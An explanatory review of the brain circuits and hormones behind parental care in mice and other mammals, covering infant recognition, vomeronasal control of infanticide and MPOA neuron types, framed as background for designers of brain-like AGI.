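# The neural and hormonal circuitry of parental care in mammals, and what a designer of brain-like AGI could copy from it

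## What is parental care in mammals, and how is its brain basis studied?

Numan (2016), in *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love*, defines parental behaviour as any behaviour towards an immature member of the same species that makes the infant more likely to survive. This includes care by mothers, fathers and alloparents, which are animals that look after young that are not their own. The brain network that produces this care is centred on the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that also regulates hunger, body temperature and mating. Neuroscientists have mapped much of the network in mice and rats. Because the network makes one animal work for the good of another, their findings may interest designers of brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical general AI that would learn and form motives by algorithms like the brain's.

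The standard laboratory measure of care is the pup retrieval test. In the version that Carcea and colleagues (2021) used in *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, a female mouse first spends 20 minutes alone in a 38 by 30 cm arena. The experimenter then places a litter of three to seven pups, one to four days old, in a corner under nesting material, waits two minutes, and moves one pup to the opposite corner. A mouse mother will usually carry the stray pup back to the nest in her mouth. If she does this within two minutes, the experimenter records a success and the time she took, and otherwise returns the pup and records a failure. A session has ten trials.

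The score is simple, but it may not show why a mouse failed. In the 2026 mouse study *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries*, a trial also counted as a failure if the mouse attacked the pup, so a low score could mean neglect or aggression. Winters, Gorssen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Automated procedure to assess pup retrieval in laboratory mice* that scoring by hand is prone to bias, and propose software that tracks the mother and pup on video.

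### The parts of care

Besides retrieving her pups, a rodent mother licks and grooms them, and nurses them by crouching over the litter. Rats often nurse with a high arched back, a posture called kyphosis. Researchers need strict definitions to count these acts. For example, *Placenta-derived SOD3 deletion impairs maternal behavior via alterations in FGF/FGFR-prolactin signaling axis* (2024) counts crouching only when the mother lies in a nursing posture with at least two pups beneath her.

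Newborn mice can barely move or keep themselves warm. Mice begin to build brood nests early in pregnancy. *The Prolactin Family of Hormones as Regulators of Maternal Mood and Behavior* (Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the brood nest from an ordinary sleeping nest, which is much smaller and doesn't hide the animals inside it.

The remaining part is defence, also called maternal aggression. In most rodent species, according to the review *Neuroendocrine regulation of female aggression* (2022), a mother's attacks on intruders increase sharply in the first week of lactation, decline over the second half of lactation and disappear around weaning. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2015), in *Wired for motherhood*, found that virgin female mice (adults with no sexual or parental experience) could acquire maternal care without acquiring maternal aggression. This is one reason to be careful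 with the phrase "maternal behaviour", which may cover several behaviours with partly different controls.

Parental behaviors also vary by species. Rats give birth to immobile young and have to carry them. Lambs can walk soon after birth and follow their mothers, so ewes do not retrieve their young. Young rhesus monkeys cling to their mothers as they travel. Numan argues that a common motivation underlies these different behaviors, because damage to certain core brain regions makes both rats and sheep lose interest in their young.

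### Who provides care, and why

Mothers provide care in nearly all mammals, and in most species they do it alone. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reports that males contribute in only 3–5% of species. *Male care and life history traits in mammals* (West and Capellini, 2016) gives a higher figure of about 10% of species. *Paternal care and litter size coevolution in mammals* (2016) gives around 10% of genera, a looser count because one species with male care is enough to include its whole genus. Definitions probably account for some of the gap. Some biologists count any male action that helps young animals, related or not, while others count only what a father does for his own offspring that leaves his other offspring worse off (*Evolution of Genomic Imprinting with Biparental Care*, 2008).

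Care by animals other than the parents (alloparental care) is found in more species than care by fathers. Jamieson and Kohl put it at 30–50% of mammal species, although much of it is occasional. Help is regular or obligatory mainly in cooperative breeders, such as meerkats and common marmosets, which make up 10–20% of mammal species. The helpers are often older siblings that have stayed in the family group, so they share many genes with the infants they carry or feed.

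Lactation can raise a female's daily energy use up to fourfold, as West and Capellini note, and a caring male may lose foraging time, body condition and chances to mate. Selection still favours care when it adds more to an animal's lifetime reproduction than other uses of the same time and energy would. This is usually true for mothers, because mammals have few offspring compared with other vertebrates and many of those offspring die without help. The mother has also already invested in the pregnancy, and only she makes milk. For males it depends more on circumstances, such as how certain a male's paternity is and whether he could find another mate.

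Caring for young can benefit the male too, if it lets the female breed again sooner. West and Capellini compared 529 species and found that lactation was shorter where males help. They estimate that lactation in a 10 kg mammal lasts 104 days with male care and 135 days without it. However, male care explained only about 2% more of the variation in lactation time, and a comparison across species cannot establish whether male care shortened lactation or evolved where lactation was already short.

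Parents need not understand the benefit of care to provide it. Caregivers gain nothing immediate from it, and Logeman, Horvath and colleagues (2025), in *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, take this as a sign that circuits shaped by evolution drive at least part of the behaviour. Jamieson and Kohl argue that mothers, fathers and unrelated helpers probably share one network rather than having separate circuits, because they perform much the same acts. Hormones, experience and social setting would then determine when the network operates.

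### A map of the main regions

The table lists the regions that recur most often in research on this network.

| Region | Where it is | Main role in care |
|---|---|---|
| Medial amygdala | Forebrain, in the amygdala | Combines smells with chemical signals picked up on contact, and passes them to the hypothalamus |
| Bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST) | Next to the MPOA | Processes signals from infants; contains cells that promote attacks on them |
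| Medial preoptic area (MPOA) | Front of the hypothalamus | Starts and organises caregiving; every mammal tested so far needs it to care for young |
| Paraventricular nucleus (PVN) | Hypothalamus | Holds many of the brain's oxytocin neurons |
| Ventral tegmental area (VTA) | Midbrain | Contains dopamine neurons that signal reward |
| Nucleus accumbens | Forebrain | Receives dopamine from the VTA and helps turn reward into motivated action |
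| Periaqueductal gray (PAG) | Midbrain | Turns hypothalamic signals into actions such as grooming, crouching and attack |

In outline, the smell of a pup reaches the MPOA through the medial amygdala and the BNST. The MPOA then acts on the VTA and nucleus accumbens, which affect how much the adult wants to be near the pup, and on the PAG, which helps produce the movements of caregiving. The real wiring is much less orderly. Kohl (2020), in *Parenting*, reports that one group of MPOA cells, the galanin neurons, has connections with more than 20 brain areas, many of them running in both directions.

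Chemical signals adjust the whole network. A hormone travels in the blood and can act on any organ with the right receptors, whereas a neurotransmitter passes from one neuron to others nearby. Oxytocin works in both ways. In the blood it makes the womb contract and triggers the release of milk, but little of it crosses into the brain, so its effects on behaviour depend mainly on oxytocin released within the brain.

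### What each method can show

Some methods only observe the brain. The most common activity marker is c-Fos, a protein that many neurons make after a burst of activity. Researchers let an animal care for pups, kill it an hour or so later, and stain the brain to find the cells that contain the protein. They can search the whole brain at once this way, but the signal takes minutes to hours to build up, and Kohl cautions that nobody fully understands which patterns of firing produce it. Recording methods such as fibre photometry are faster. In fibre photometry, neurons carry a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as happens during firing, and a thin optical fibre collects the light while the animal moves freely. Tracing, which uses dyes or viruses that spread along nerve fibres, shows which cells connect but not what the connections do during behaviour.

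Other methods remove tissue or genes. A lesion destroys a patch of tissue that usually contains many kinds of cell. A gene knockout removes one gene, often from the whole body and from conception. Bernard (2020), in *Optogenetics*, points out that the animal's brain may then develop abnormally, and that this may explain the change in behaviour, rather than the loss of the gene's ongoing function.

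Cell ablation is more selective. Researchers breed mice in which only the cells that use a chosen gene make the enzyme Cre, then inject a virus carrying a second gene that works only where Cre is present. If this second gene codes for a protein that triggers cell death, only the chosen cells die. The choice of marker gene matters because, as Kohl stresses, no single one picks out all the cells involved in a behaviour, or only those cells.

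The same method can give cells a protein that lets researchers turn them on or off. In optogenetics, the protein is light-sensitive, and light from an implanted fibre controls the cells within milliseconds. In chemogenetics, it is an artificial receptor that responds to an injected drug, with a slower and longer effect. Both techniques can silence cells reversibly, so researchers can compare the same animal's behaviour with and without the silencing. Artificial activation may not resemble natural firing, though. In male mice, weak optogenetic stimulation of one class of medial amygdala neurons promotes pup grooming, while stronger stimulation of the same class can trigger infanticide.

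### Active, necessary and sufficient

A cell group may be active during a behaviour, necessary for it, or sufficient to produce it, and each claim needs its own experiment. *Edinger-Westphal peptidergic neurons enable maternal preparatory nesting* (Topilko, Diaz and colleagues, 2022) tested all three for nest building in mice.

The researchers first gave pregnant and non-pregnant mice either fresh nesting material or a control object, then mapped c-Fos, a marker of recent neural activity, across the brain. The Edinger-Westphal nucleus, a midbrain cluster better known for its part in an eye reflex, was one of the few regions that stood out in pregnant mice that built nests. Among its peptide-releasing neurons, 62% contained c-Fos in pregnant builders and 37% in virgin builders. Photometry in virgin females showed that activity began to rise 10 to 15 seconds before nesting started, but it also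 rose when the mice woke and fell when they went to sleep. On this evidence alone, the cells might have tracked wakefulness without influencing nest building.

To test whether the cells were necessary, the researchers killed most of them. During pregnancy, 10% of the treated females reliably built brood nests, compared with 78% of controls. The treated females still retrieved pups normally, and once they had pups in the cage, they built nests as readily as other mothers. The neurons are therefore necessary for preparing a nest in advance but not for nest building in general, which shows why a claim of necessity should always state its conditions.

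The evidence that activating these neurons is sufficient to cause nesting was weaker. Thirty-second bursts of light made awake virgin females switch to nesting in about 20% of stimulations, against 1% in control animals, and longer chemogenetic activation did not change nesting time. These results suggest that the neurons promote nesting but that activating them does not reliably trigger it.

Activating and silencing the same neurons can also give results that seem to conflict. Logeman and colleagues studied a group of neurons close to the MPOA that responded to the arrival of pups in mouse mothers, but not in fathers or virgins of either sex. Activating these neurons in seven virgin females increased crouching and sped up retrieval, but silencing them in seven mothers changed little. The researchers suspect that mothers have backup mechanisms. This is plausible, although an experiment with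 seven animals could easily miss a modest effect.

Kohl goes further, arguing that no single population of neurons can be strictly necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, because behaviour arises from activity across the whole brain. In this literature, "necessary" means that removing the cells impaired the behaviour in the animals and conditions tested, and "sufficient" means that activating them made the behaviour more likely in an otherwise intact brain.

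### Limits of the evidence

Most experiments use laboratory mice and rats, while fewer use sheep, voles and marmosets. The most precise genetic tools are available mainly for mice. After many generations of selective breeding, laboratory mice are less aggressive than wild ones. The proportion of virgin females that care for pups at first meeting also varies by strain.

Results from one rodent species may not carry over to another. Stagkourakis and colleagues (2020) gave fathers from a common rat strain and a common mouse strain the same retrieval test, and found high levels of care only in the mice (*A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation*). Researchers have studied mothers and virgin females far more than fathers, and Jamieson and Kohl describe the brain basis of fatherhood as much less well understood.

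The test setting also limits these studies. An arena the size of a large tray usually holds one adult, some bedding and a few pups, often taken from another litter. Wild parents also have to find food, avoid predators and deal with other adults, and those demands are hard to reproduce in a cage.

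## How does an adult's brain recognise an infant?

In a retrieval test, a mouse usually hears and smells the stray pup before she touches it. Jamieson and Kohl describe a sequence in which sound and airborne odour help the adult detect and find a pup, then touch and chemicals picked up by contact become important once she reaches it. Sight is clearly important to human adults, who respond to infants' faces. Its role in rodents is less certain, because researchers usually test them in darkness or dim light.

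### The approach

Mouse pups outside the nest give ultrasonic calls, which are too high for humans to hear. These calls alone can start a search. *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries* notes that mothers will move towards a loudspeaker playing recorded pup calls.

In mouse mothers, pup odour and pup calls together promote approach more strongly than either does alone. The combination also produces more c-Fos, a marker of recent neural activity, in both the BNST and the MPOA. The two cues therefore begin to combine before the mother reaches the pup.

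At close range, the adult explores the pup with her snout. In female rats, numbing the area around the mouth impairs retrieval. The rat may no longer be able to feel what she has found, or a numb mouth may make it harder to grip a pup. Researchers know more about touch during nursing. In rats, suckling activates cells in the posterior intralaminar thalamus, which also relays information about pup calls to oxytocin neurons. Some of these cells connect to the galanin neurons of the MPOA, so signals from contact with a pup can reach the caregiving network fairly directly.

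### Losing one sense or two

Beach and Jaynes (1956) tested which senses lactating rats need to respond to their young. Removing one sense had little effect on the mothers' responses, but removing two or more impaired them much more severely. Jamieson and Kohl read this as a sign that the cues are partly redundant. A rat that cannot smell a pup can still hear and feel it, which is usually enough. Without two of its senses, a rat may have too little information to tell a pup from any other small, warm object.

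This arrangement lets a pup receive care even if it is silent or smells of something else. However, the senses are not equally important. In mice, disrupting the main sense of smell is enough to impair maternal behaviour, especially retrieval. The rats in the 1956 experiment were already nursing, so they may have learned some of the cues that made up for the missing one.

### Two routes for smell

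Mice have two smell systems. The main system detects airborne molecules in the lining of the nose and sends signals to the olfactory bulb, which connects to the medial amygdala and the BNST. The second begins in the vomeronasal organ, a separate structure in the nose that detects less volatile chemicals, mostly by contact. Its signals pass through the accessory olfactory bulb to the medial amygdala, where the two systems meet.

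Samuelsen and Meredith (2009) showed that the medial amygdala can depend heavily on input from the vomeronasal organ. They removed the organ from sexually inexperienced male mice, exposed them to several biologically important scents, and measured markers of neural activity. Without the organ, none of the scents raised activity in the medial amygdala significantly above control levels.

In sheep, the medial amygdala also helps a mother learn which lamb is hers. When researchers temporarily silenced it with a local anaesthetic in the first hours after birth, ewes later had trouble recognising their lamb's odour. Mouse mothers are less selective and will retrieve pups from other litters.

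### Removing the vomeronasal organ

Virgin male mice often attack pups, while fathers care for them. *Behavioral Transition from Attack to Parenting in Male Mice* (Tachikawa, Yoshihara and Kuroda, 2013) compared c-Fos, a marker of neural activity, in the brains of virgins and fathers after they had met pups. Neurons along the vomeronasal pathway were much more active in the virgins. When the researchers removed the vomeronasal organ from virgin males, the mice stopped attacking pups and began to care for them. The same operation made no difference to fathers' care, according to the Society for Neuroscience (2013).

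Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, reached a similar result by a genetic method. They compared 11 virgin male mice that lacked Trpc2, an ion channel that vomeronasal neurons need to signal, with 17 that had one working copy of the gene. The males without the channel attacked pups far less often, and many retrieved pups, built nests and crouched over the litter. They still showed less parental care than females with the same mutation.

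Surgery and gene deletion both produced a switch from attack to care. This result is fairly convincing because the two methods have different weaknesses and are unlikely to have both produced it by accident.

Wu and colleagues also found that meeting pups activated the MPOA in virgin males without the channel, as it does in fathers, but not in ordinary virgin males. Virgin males therefore already have a working circuit for care, which vomeronasal signals normally suppress.

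Part of the change in fathers seems to happen in the nose. RIKEN's *The parenting switch* (2013) reports that in fathers, the sensory neurons of the vomeronasal organ responded less to pups than they did in virgins. It lists three possible reasons: fewer receptors on the cells, the death of some cells, or a change in how pheromones enter the organ. *Detection of pup odors by non-canonical adult vomeronasal neurons*, by Nakahara and colleagues, provides some evidence against cell death. In one unusual type of vomeronasal cell, pups activated 27.4% of the cells in virgin males but only 3.1% in fathers, although both groups had similar numbers of these cells. Other cell types may behave differently.

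The vomeronasal organ can promote attacks, but in females some of its signals may also support care. In *Sensory Detection by the Vomeronasal Organ Modulates Experience-Dependent Social Behaviors*, researchers disabled one layer of the organ in virgin female mice with no experience of pups. Of these females, 58% retrieved pups, compared with 92% of controls. They also took longer to do so, although they spent more time sniffing the pups first. Experiments with the Trpc2 mutation have given conflicting results on whether vomeronasal signals support care in females.

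### What makes a male attack

The removal experiments show that virgin males need vomeronasal signals to attack pups, but not which features of a pup provoke the attack. In *Multisensory Logic of Infant-Directed Aggression by Males*, Isogai, Wu and colleagues (2018) tried to build an artificial pup that virgin males would attack. They had already seen these males attack dead pups, and attack in complete darkness, so movement, warmth, calls and sight could not be essential.

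The researchers made silicone dummies with the size, shape and texture of a pup, and coated them with pup salivary gland extract, adult male urine or salt solution. Males bit the dummies coated with gland extract much as they would bite a real pup, although dead pups provoked faster and longer attacks. The dummies coated with salt solution provoked only a few attacks. Adult male urine, which makes males fight each other, was less effective than the gland extract at provoking attacks.

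They then gave 15 males saliva-coated dummies of four shapes:

| Dummy | Response of virgin males |
|---|---|
| Brick with sharp edges | No clear aggression |
| Blob with a pup-like head and body but no legs | No clear aggression |
| Brick with legs and a tail | Some aggression |
| Realistic pup | Strongest aggression |

A brick with legs and a tail worked better than a smooth body shaped roughly like a mouse. The males probably noticed the limbs by touch, because high-speed video showed them examining pups closely with their mouths and faces.

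The chemical signal was just as crude. Isogai and colleagues identified seven vomeronasal receptors that accounted for 92% of the vomeronasal neurons that pups activated. None was specific to pups, because each also responded to the scent of adult males or females.

The researchers identified two of the chemicals involved: a protein in the saliva of pups and adult females, and haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Tests with fostered litters suggested that most of the haemoglobin came from the mother, probably from blood left in the nest at birth. It still activated the receptors after three weeks at room temperature, which is about as long as pups take to reach weaning. A male can therefore use it to detect a recent birth, even though it is not a signal from the infant itself.

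Adding these two proteins to a dummy did not increase attacks, so other chemicals must also contribute. Deleting two of the receptors reduced attacks and increased care. Of 30 virgin males without either receptor, 17% attacked pups and 23% cared for them, whereas 53% of 67 normal males attacked and 3% cared. The other 60% of males without the receptors did neither within 30 minutes, although they sniffed the pups at length. Because fewer than a quarter cared for pups, Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Neuroscientists uncover sensory switches controlling infanticide and parental behaviour in mice* (2018) overstates the effect when it describes the deletions as turning attackers into nurturing adults. The five remaining receptors may have kept care suppressed in the others.

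Males that attacked started about as quickly, and continued for about as long, whichever receptors they had. The vomeronasal signals therefore seem to influence whether a male attacks rather than how he attacks. Researchers disagree about which receptors matter most. *Pregnancy Changes the Response of the Vomeronasal and Olfactory Systems to Pups* cites a proposal that virgin males rely on a different class, which detects volatile chemicals.

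### How the brain learns the sound of a pup

Pup calls reach the primary auditory cortex, the first area of the cortex to process sound. Female mice need only the left side to recognise the calls and use them to retrieve pups efficiently. Schiavo and colleagues (2020) asked how much of this ability is innate. According to NYU Langone's description of the study, female mice with no pups of their own hurried to fetch crying pups, and the sound activated cells in their auditory cortex. Females with little experience responded only to a narrow range of cries, but after living with an experienced caregiver they recognised more variations and retrieved the pups quickly.

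These results suggest that a mouse has some innate sensitivity to typical pup calls and learns the rest. But the innate part may be weak. *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries* describes inexperienced virgins as generally unreliable at retrieving pups until they have spent several days with a mother and litter. Differences between mouse strains, or between the calls the pups made in each experiment, could explain some of the disagreement.

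Carcea and colleagues followed this learning day by day in *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*. They implanted electrodes in the left auditory cortex of virgin females, housed them with mothers and pups for four days, and tested each day whether they would retrieve pups. Responses to recorded pup calls grew stronger up to the day each virgin first retrieved a pup. The virgins' brains release oxytocin during this period, so the timing fits the idea that oxytocin helps the cortex learn the calls. The timing alone does not show that the stronger responses caused the retrieval.

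The change is also selective. *Genetic tagging of active neurons in auditory cortex reveals maternal plasticity* compared the ultrasonic calls of isolated pups with the lower-pitched calls that pups make as they struggle to reach a nipple. Mouse mothers had many more auditory cortex neurons that responded to ultrasonic calls, but showed no such increase for the lower-pitched ones. Neurons that responded to one ultrasonic pup call tended to respond to others as well, which would help a mother to recognise pups whose calls vary.

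Smell seems to help female mice learn what a pup sounds like. Neurons in the basolateral amygdala carry information about pup odour to the auditory cortex, and experience with pups strengthens these neurons' influence there. A female may therefore learn the sound partly because it comes with a smell that already matters to her.

### Why an unpleasant call can still bring help

An infant's distress call can be unpleasant to the adult that recognises it. Lecca and colleagues (2023), whose work Jamieson and Kohl review, traced a pathway in female mice from the BNST to the lateral habenula, a small brain region that responds to unpleasant events. Pup distress calls activated the habenula neurons that receive this input. The activity of these neurons reflected how aversive the calls were, and they were also active while the females retrieved pups.

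The female may fetch the pup partly to stop its distress calls. In support of this, damaging or silencing the lateral habenula in first-time rodent mothers disrupts retrieval. But it also disrupts nest building, which has no obvious connection to stopping the calls, so the habenula may have a wider role in care.

Repeated exposure to pups weakens the pathway from the BNST to the habenula, even as females become better at retrieving them. If females helped only because the call was unpleasant, they should become less willing to help. More likely, aversion helps an inexperienced female respond at first, and other motives, such as the reward of contact with pups, become more important later.

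### A more selective signal from the MPOA

Carta and colleagues (2025), whose study Jamieson and Kohl also review, examined one output of the MPOA, which runs from the galanin neurons to the perifornical area, another part of the hypothalamus. In female mice, this output responded to live pups and pup odour, but not to recorded pup calls or pup-like objects.

Recorded calls can therefore draw a mother across a cage without activating this pathway. That would make sense if sound mainly helped her find the source, while odour provided better evidence that the source was a pup. The result applies to only one output of the MPOA. Sound does affect the MPOA as a whole, since adding calls to pup odour increases its c-Fos response.

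### A detector that depends on its owner

An adult mouse's brain recognises a pup by combining several cues that are unreliable on their own, and experience adds detail to at least some of them. Researchers know of no chemical that only pups produce and that every adult mouse recognises as a sign of an infant. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen described insects, fish and birds in which a single simple feature can trigger an instinctive behaviour. Isogai and colleagues argue that this model does not apply easily to mammals, and the evidence from mice supports them.

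A chemical unique to pups would help parents find them, but it would also help infanticidal males. Isogai and colleagues suggest that selection would therefore have worked against such a signal. Because the cues are not unique to pups, adults make mistakes, as when a male attacks a piece of scented silicone.

An adult's response to the same combination of cues also depends on its state. A virgin male that attacks pups will usually care for them once he has become a father. An account of recognition therefore has to include the adult's state as well as the infant's features. It also has to solve a form of the symbol-grounding problem by explaining how crude innate cues lead the brain to the right learned category, so that an innate drive can attach to a learned concept.

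## Which neurons switch caregiving on?

Signals from a pup and signals about the adult's own state must come together somewhere in the brain before care can begin. The medial preoptic area (MPOA) has been the main candidate since 1974, when Numan published *Medial preoptic area and maternal behavior in the female rat*. In the early lesion studies that Jamieson and Kohl summarise, female rats with MPOA damage stopped retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, but had no gross problems with movement or perception. The damage therefore probably removed their motivation to care or their ability to organise care.

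Later lesion studies in mice, marmosets and sheep gave similar results. Conversely, electrically stimulating the MPOA, or delivering oestradiol or prolactin directly into it, can produce maternal-like behaviour in virgin females and in males.

Lesions could not show which MPOA cells mattered for care, and the area also helps control mating, body temperature and the release of reproductive hormones. The review *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* reports that the dorsolateral (upper, outer) part matters most for retrieval in rats. In mice, *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* singles out the central part. But even these smaller areas contain a mixture of cells.

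### Finding the active cells

Wu and colleagues tried to separate this mixture in their study of galanin neurons. They first checked whether parenting and mating use the same MPOA cells. After a neuron is active, c-Fos RNA appears in its nucleus and later moves into the rest of the cell, so the RNA's position shows roughly when the neuron was active. The researchers gave male mice two five-minute episodes of behaviour, 30 minutes apart. About 70% of the active cells overlapped when both episodes involved the same behaviour, compared with only 20–30% when one was parenting and the other mating.

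They then checked the cells active during parenting for more than 20 genetic markers. Galanin was the best match, present in 38% of the active MPOA cells in virgin females, 44% in mothers and 33% in fathers, well above its share of all MPOA neurons. Attacks on pups did not activate galanin neurons more than chance would predict.

More than half of the cells active during parenting did not make galanin, and only 17–27% of galanin neurons were active. Males and females had similar numbers of galanin neurons, so a shortage of these cells cannot explain why virgin males attack pups.

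### Removing and activating galanin neurons

To find out whether care depends on these neurons, Wu and colleagues used a virus carrying a toxin gene to kill about 60% of them on average. They tested three groups of mice:

- **Virgin females.** Fifteen females that had lost more than half of their galanin neurons retrieved fewer pups, built less nest and crouched less than 15 controls. Some of them attacked pups.
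- **Mothers.** All eight controls retrieved four out of four pups. Most of the eight mothers with heavy cell loss failed to retrieve.
- **Fathers.** Only 2 of 14 fathers with heavy cell loss cared for pups, compared with 9 of 12 controls.

The fathers still moved and fought other males normally. Killing a similar number of MPOA cells of a different type, those that make the enzyme tyrosine hydroxylase, did not affect fathers' care. General damage from the toxin is therefore an unlikely explanation.

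Cell loss was less closely related to behaviour than these figures suggest. Among 23 treated virgin females, the number of surviving galanin neurons explained only about a fifth of the variation in maternal behaviour. Among 15 treated fathers, the relationship was not statistically significant. Most galanin neurons are not active during parenting, so some mice may have lost more of the cells that matter for it.

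No mother or father that had lost many of their galanin neurons attacked a pup. Wu and colleagues conclude that these neurons help restrain attacks in virgin females, but that another mechanism suppresses attacks once an animal has mated.

The activation experiment used optogenetics in virgin males that were known to attack pups. The researchers switched the light on for a few seconds whenever a male touched a pup with his snout. Six males attacked in 2 of 18 trials with the light on and in 18 of 19 trials with it off. When stimulated, they also groomed the pups often and at length.

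However, the light produced only one part of care, grooming. In eight fathers, it increased grooming and reduced crouching. Care as a whole depends on galanin neurons, but activating them all at once does not produce the whole sequence. Their natural pattern of activity may differ, or other neurons may have to be active at the same time.

### One population with several outputs

*Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* (Kohl, Babayan and colleagues, 2018) examined how one group of cells could affect so many parts of care. Tracing with a modified rabies virus showed that galanin neurons receive signals from many areas, and that these areas were much the same in male and female mice. The MPOA itself was the largest single source, with about 20% of the input cells.

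The researchers combined the tracing with c-Fos and found that the active inputs differed between mothers, fathers and virgin females. Some inputs from reward-related areas were active during care in mothers and fathers, but not in virgin females. Inputs from the medial amygdala and BNST, which carry vomeronasal signals, were active in fathers and virgin females but not in mothers. Different inputs may therefore produce much the same behaviour towards a pup in different animals.

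The researchers next mapped the outputs by injecting tracers of different colours into pairs of target areas. Few galanin neurons contained both tracers. Most galanin neurons seem to belong to one of several pools, each with its own main target and its own zone within the MPOA. Each pool receives a broad mix of inputs, although the proportions vary. For example, the pool that projects to the VTA gets an unusually large share from the nucleus accumbens.

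The pools were also active at different times. Recordings showed that galanin neurons as a whole became more active when mice sniffed, groomed or retrieved pups. The pool projecting to the PAG was active specifically during grooming, while the pool projecting to the medial amygdala was active during most parts of care.

Finally, Kohl and colleagues used light to stimulate or silence individual outputs. They watched how the mice treated pups and counted how often each mouse climbed over a barrier in the cage to reach them. Each stimulation test used about ten virgin mice of each sex, while the silencing tests used only virgin females.

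| Output of galanin neurons | Effect of stimulation | Effect of silencing |
|---|---|---|
| To the PAG | More pup grooming in both sexes; fewer attacks on pups by virgin males; no change in barrier crossing | Less grooming |
| To the VTA | More barrier crossing in both sexes; no change in how mice treated pups | Less barrier crossing |
| To the medial amygdala | Little change in care; less fighting between males, and less sniffing of a male intruder by females | No effect on interest in an intruder |

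Most galanin neurons are inhibitory, and those that project to the PAG connect to other inhibitory neurons there. They probably cause grooming by inhibiting neurons that would otherwise suppress it.

Stimulating the galanin neurons' output to the VTA made virgin males climb the barrier more often, but they then attacked the pups on the other side. This shows that the motivation to reach a pup is separable from caring for it. Kohl and colleagues argue that this combination would not normally occur, because galanin neurons are naturally active only during parental interactions.

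The recordings offer limited support for the idea that the neurons projecting to the VTA motivate care. Their activity did not change significantly during any part of care, and only 4 of 12 mice showed a weak response on entering the nest. Silencing this projection did reduce barrier crossing, so it probably contributes to motivation in virgin females. It is less clear how strongly mice use it in ordinary parenting.

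### Overlapping cell types

Galanin is one of several markers researchers have used to study MPOA neurons involved in care. Two others are the genes for oestrogen receptor alpha (*Esr1*) and the calcitonin receptor. A single neuron can express all three.

*Esr1* is the most widely expressed of them. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Medial preoptic area in mice is capable of mediating sexually dimorphic behaviors*, found it in 53% of MPOA neurons in both sexes. They also found it in about half of galanin neurons, whereas Jamieson and Kohl report about 80%. The figures may differ because they come from different parts of the MPOA, or from methods that are not equally sensitive to weak gene activity.

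| Marker | Overlap with the other markers in mice | Part of care most closely linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Galanin | 50–80% also have *Esr1* | Grooming |
| *Esr1* | 15–30% also make galanin | Approach and retrieval |
| Calcitonin receptor | In mothers, 70–85% also have *Esr1* and about 20% make galanin | Most parts of care, including retrieval under risk |

Evidence for the division between grooming and retrieval comes partly from Fang and colleagues (2018), who studied *Esr1* neurons in female mice. NYU Langone reports that chemically stimulating these neurons made mothers pick up their pups immediately and made virgin females retrieve pups. Blocking activity in the same cells stopped retrieval. Stimulating only the fibres that run from these neurons to the VTA made mothers retrieve pups within seconds.

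This effect is stronger than the one Kohl and colleagues saw when they stimulated galanin neurons' output to the same region. That stimulation made mice cross a barrier but did not change how they treated pups. The two experiments used different cells and, in part, different animals. Most *Esr1* neurons do not make galanin, so cells without galanin may carry much of the signal for retrieval. The mothers were also already prepared to care for pups, while the virgins may not have been.

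The review *Reproductive function and behaviors* describes an experiment in which researchers used light to silence *Esr1* neurons at chosen moments. Females that had started to approach a pup were less likely to make contact, and those that had started a retrieval were less likely to finish it. Silencing the neurons once a female was crouching over her pups had no effect. *Esr1* neurons therefore seem to help a female complete the active stages of care, but she does not need them to stay in a nursing posture.

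### What a mother will risk

A standard retrieval test is easy for a mouse, because the pup is a short walk away in a safe cage. Kumi Kuroda's team at the Japanese research institute RIKEN wanted to know what makes a mother retrieve pups when doing so is unpleasant. They looked for genes that were active in the same central MPOA cells as c-Fos during care, and the calcitonin receptor gene was the best match of 20 candidates. In the brain, this receptor responds mainly to amylin, a peptide that other MPOA neurons release. Mothers had more MPOA neurons with the receptor than virgin females, males or fathers.

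RIKEN's *Why moms take risks to protect their infants* (2021) reports that when researchers silenced these neurons in female mice, the mice left pups scattered around the cage, even after giving birth to their own. Nursing and nest building also suffered, and many pups would have died without the researchers' help.

The team then moved the retrieval test to an elevated maze with exposed arms, which mice find mildly frightening. Virgin females that had retrieved pups in their home cage refused to do so on the maze, but mothers always retrieved them. When the researchers roughly halved the level of the calcitonin receptor, mothers hesitated and took much longer. *Calcitonin receptor signaling in the medial preoptic area enables risk-taking maternal care* (Yoshihara, Tokita and colleagues, 2021) also reports that reducing amylin impaired care under risk.

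Silencing the neurons removed care almost entirely, but weakening one of their receptors mostly affected care that required the mother to take a risk. This suggests that the brain can adjust the strength of caregiving without switching it on or off. In the maze test, though, a mother might go out because she wants the pups more or because she fears the maze less, and the time she takes to retrieve them doesn't show which.

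K. Wu and colleagues (2025), whose study Jamieson and Kohl review, confronted mouse mothers with a more direct threat. The mothers tended to run towards an exposed pup and carry it to safety instead of fleeing. This response seems to depend on a pathway from the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in flexible behaviour, to *Esr1* neurons in the MPOA. The cortical cells in this pathway were more active when mothers responded to threats than during ordinary care.

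A mother's willingness to take risks may therefore have at least two sources. Higher levels of the calcitonin receptor could make her more motivated in general, while the cortical pathway could redirect her behaviour when a particular threat appears. Nobody has yet shown how the two work together.

### Command centre or shared hub?

Wu and colleagues wrote that manipulating galanin neurons switches parental behaviour on or off in mice. This fits the idea that the MPOA is a control centre for parenting, which the results of removing or silencing its cells also support. Few other brain regions affect so many parts of care so strongly.

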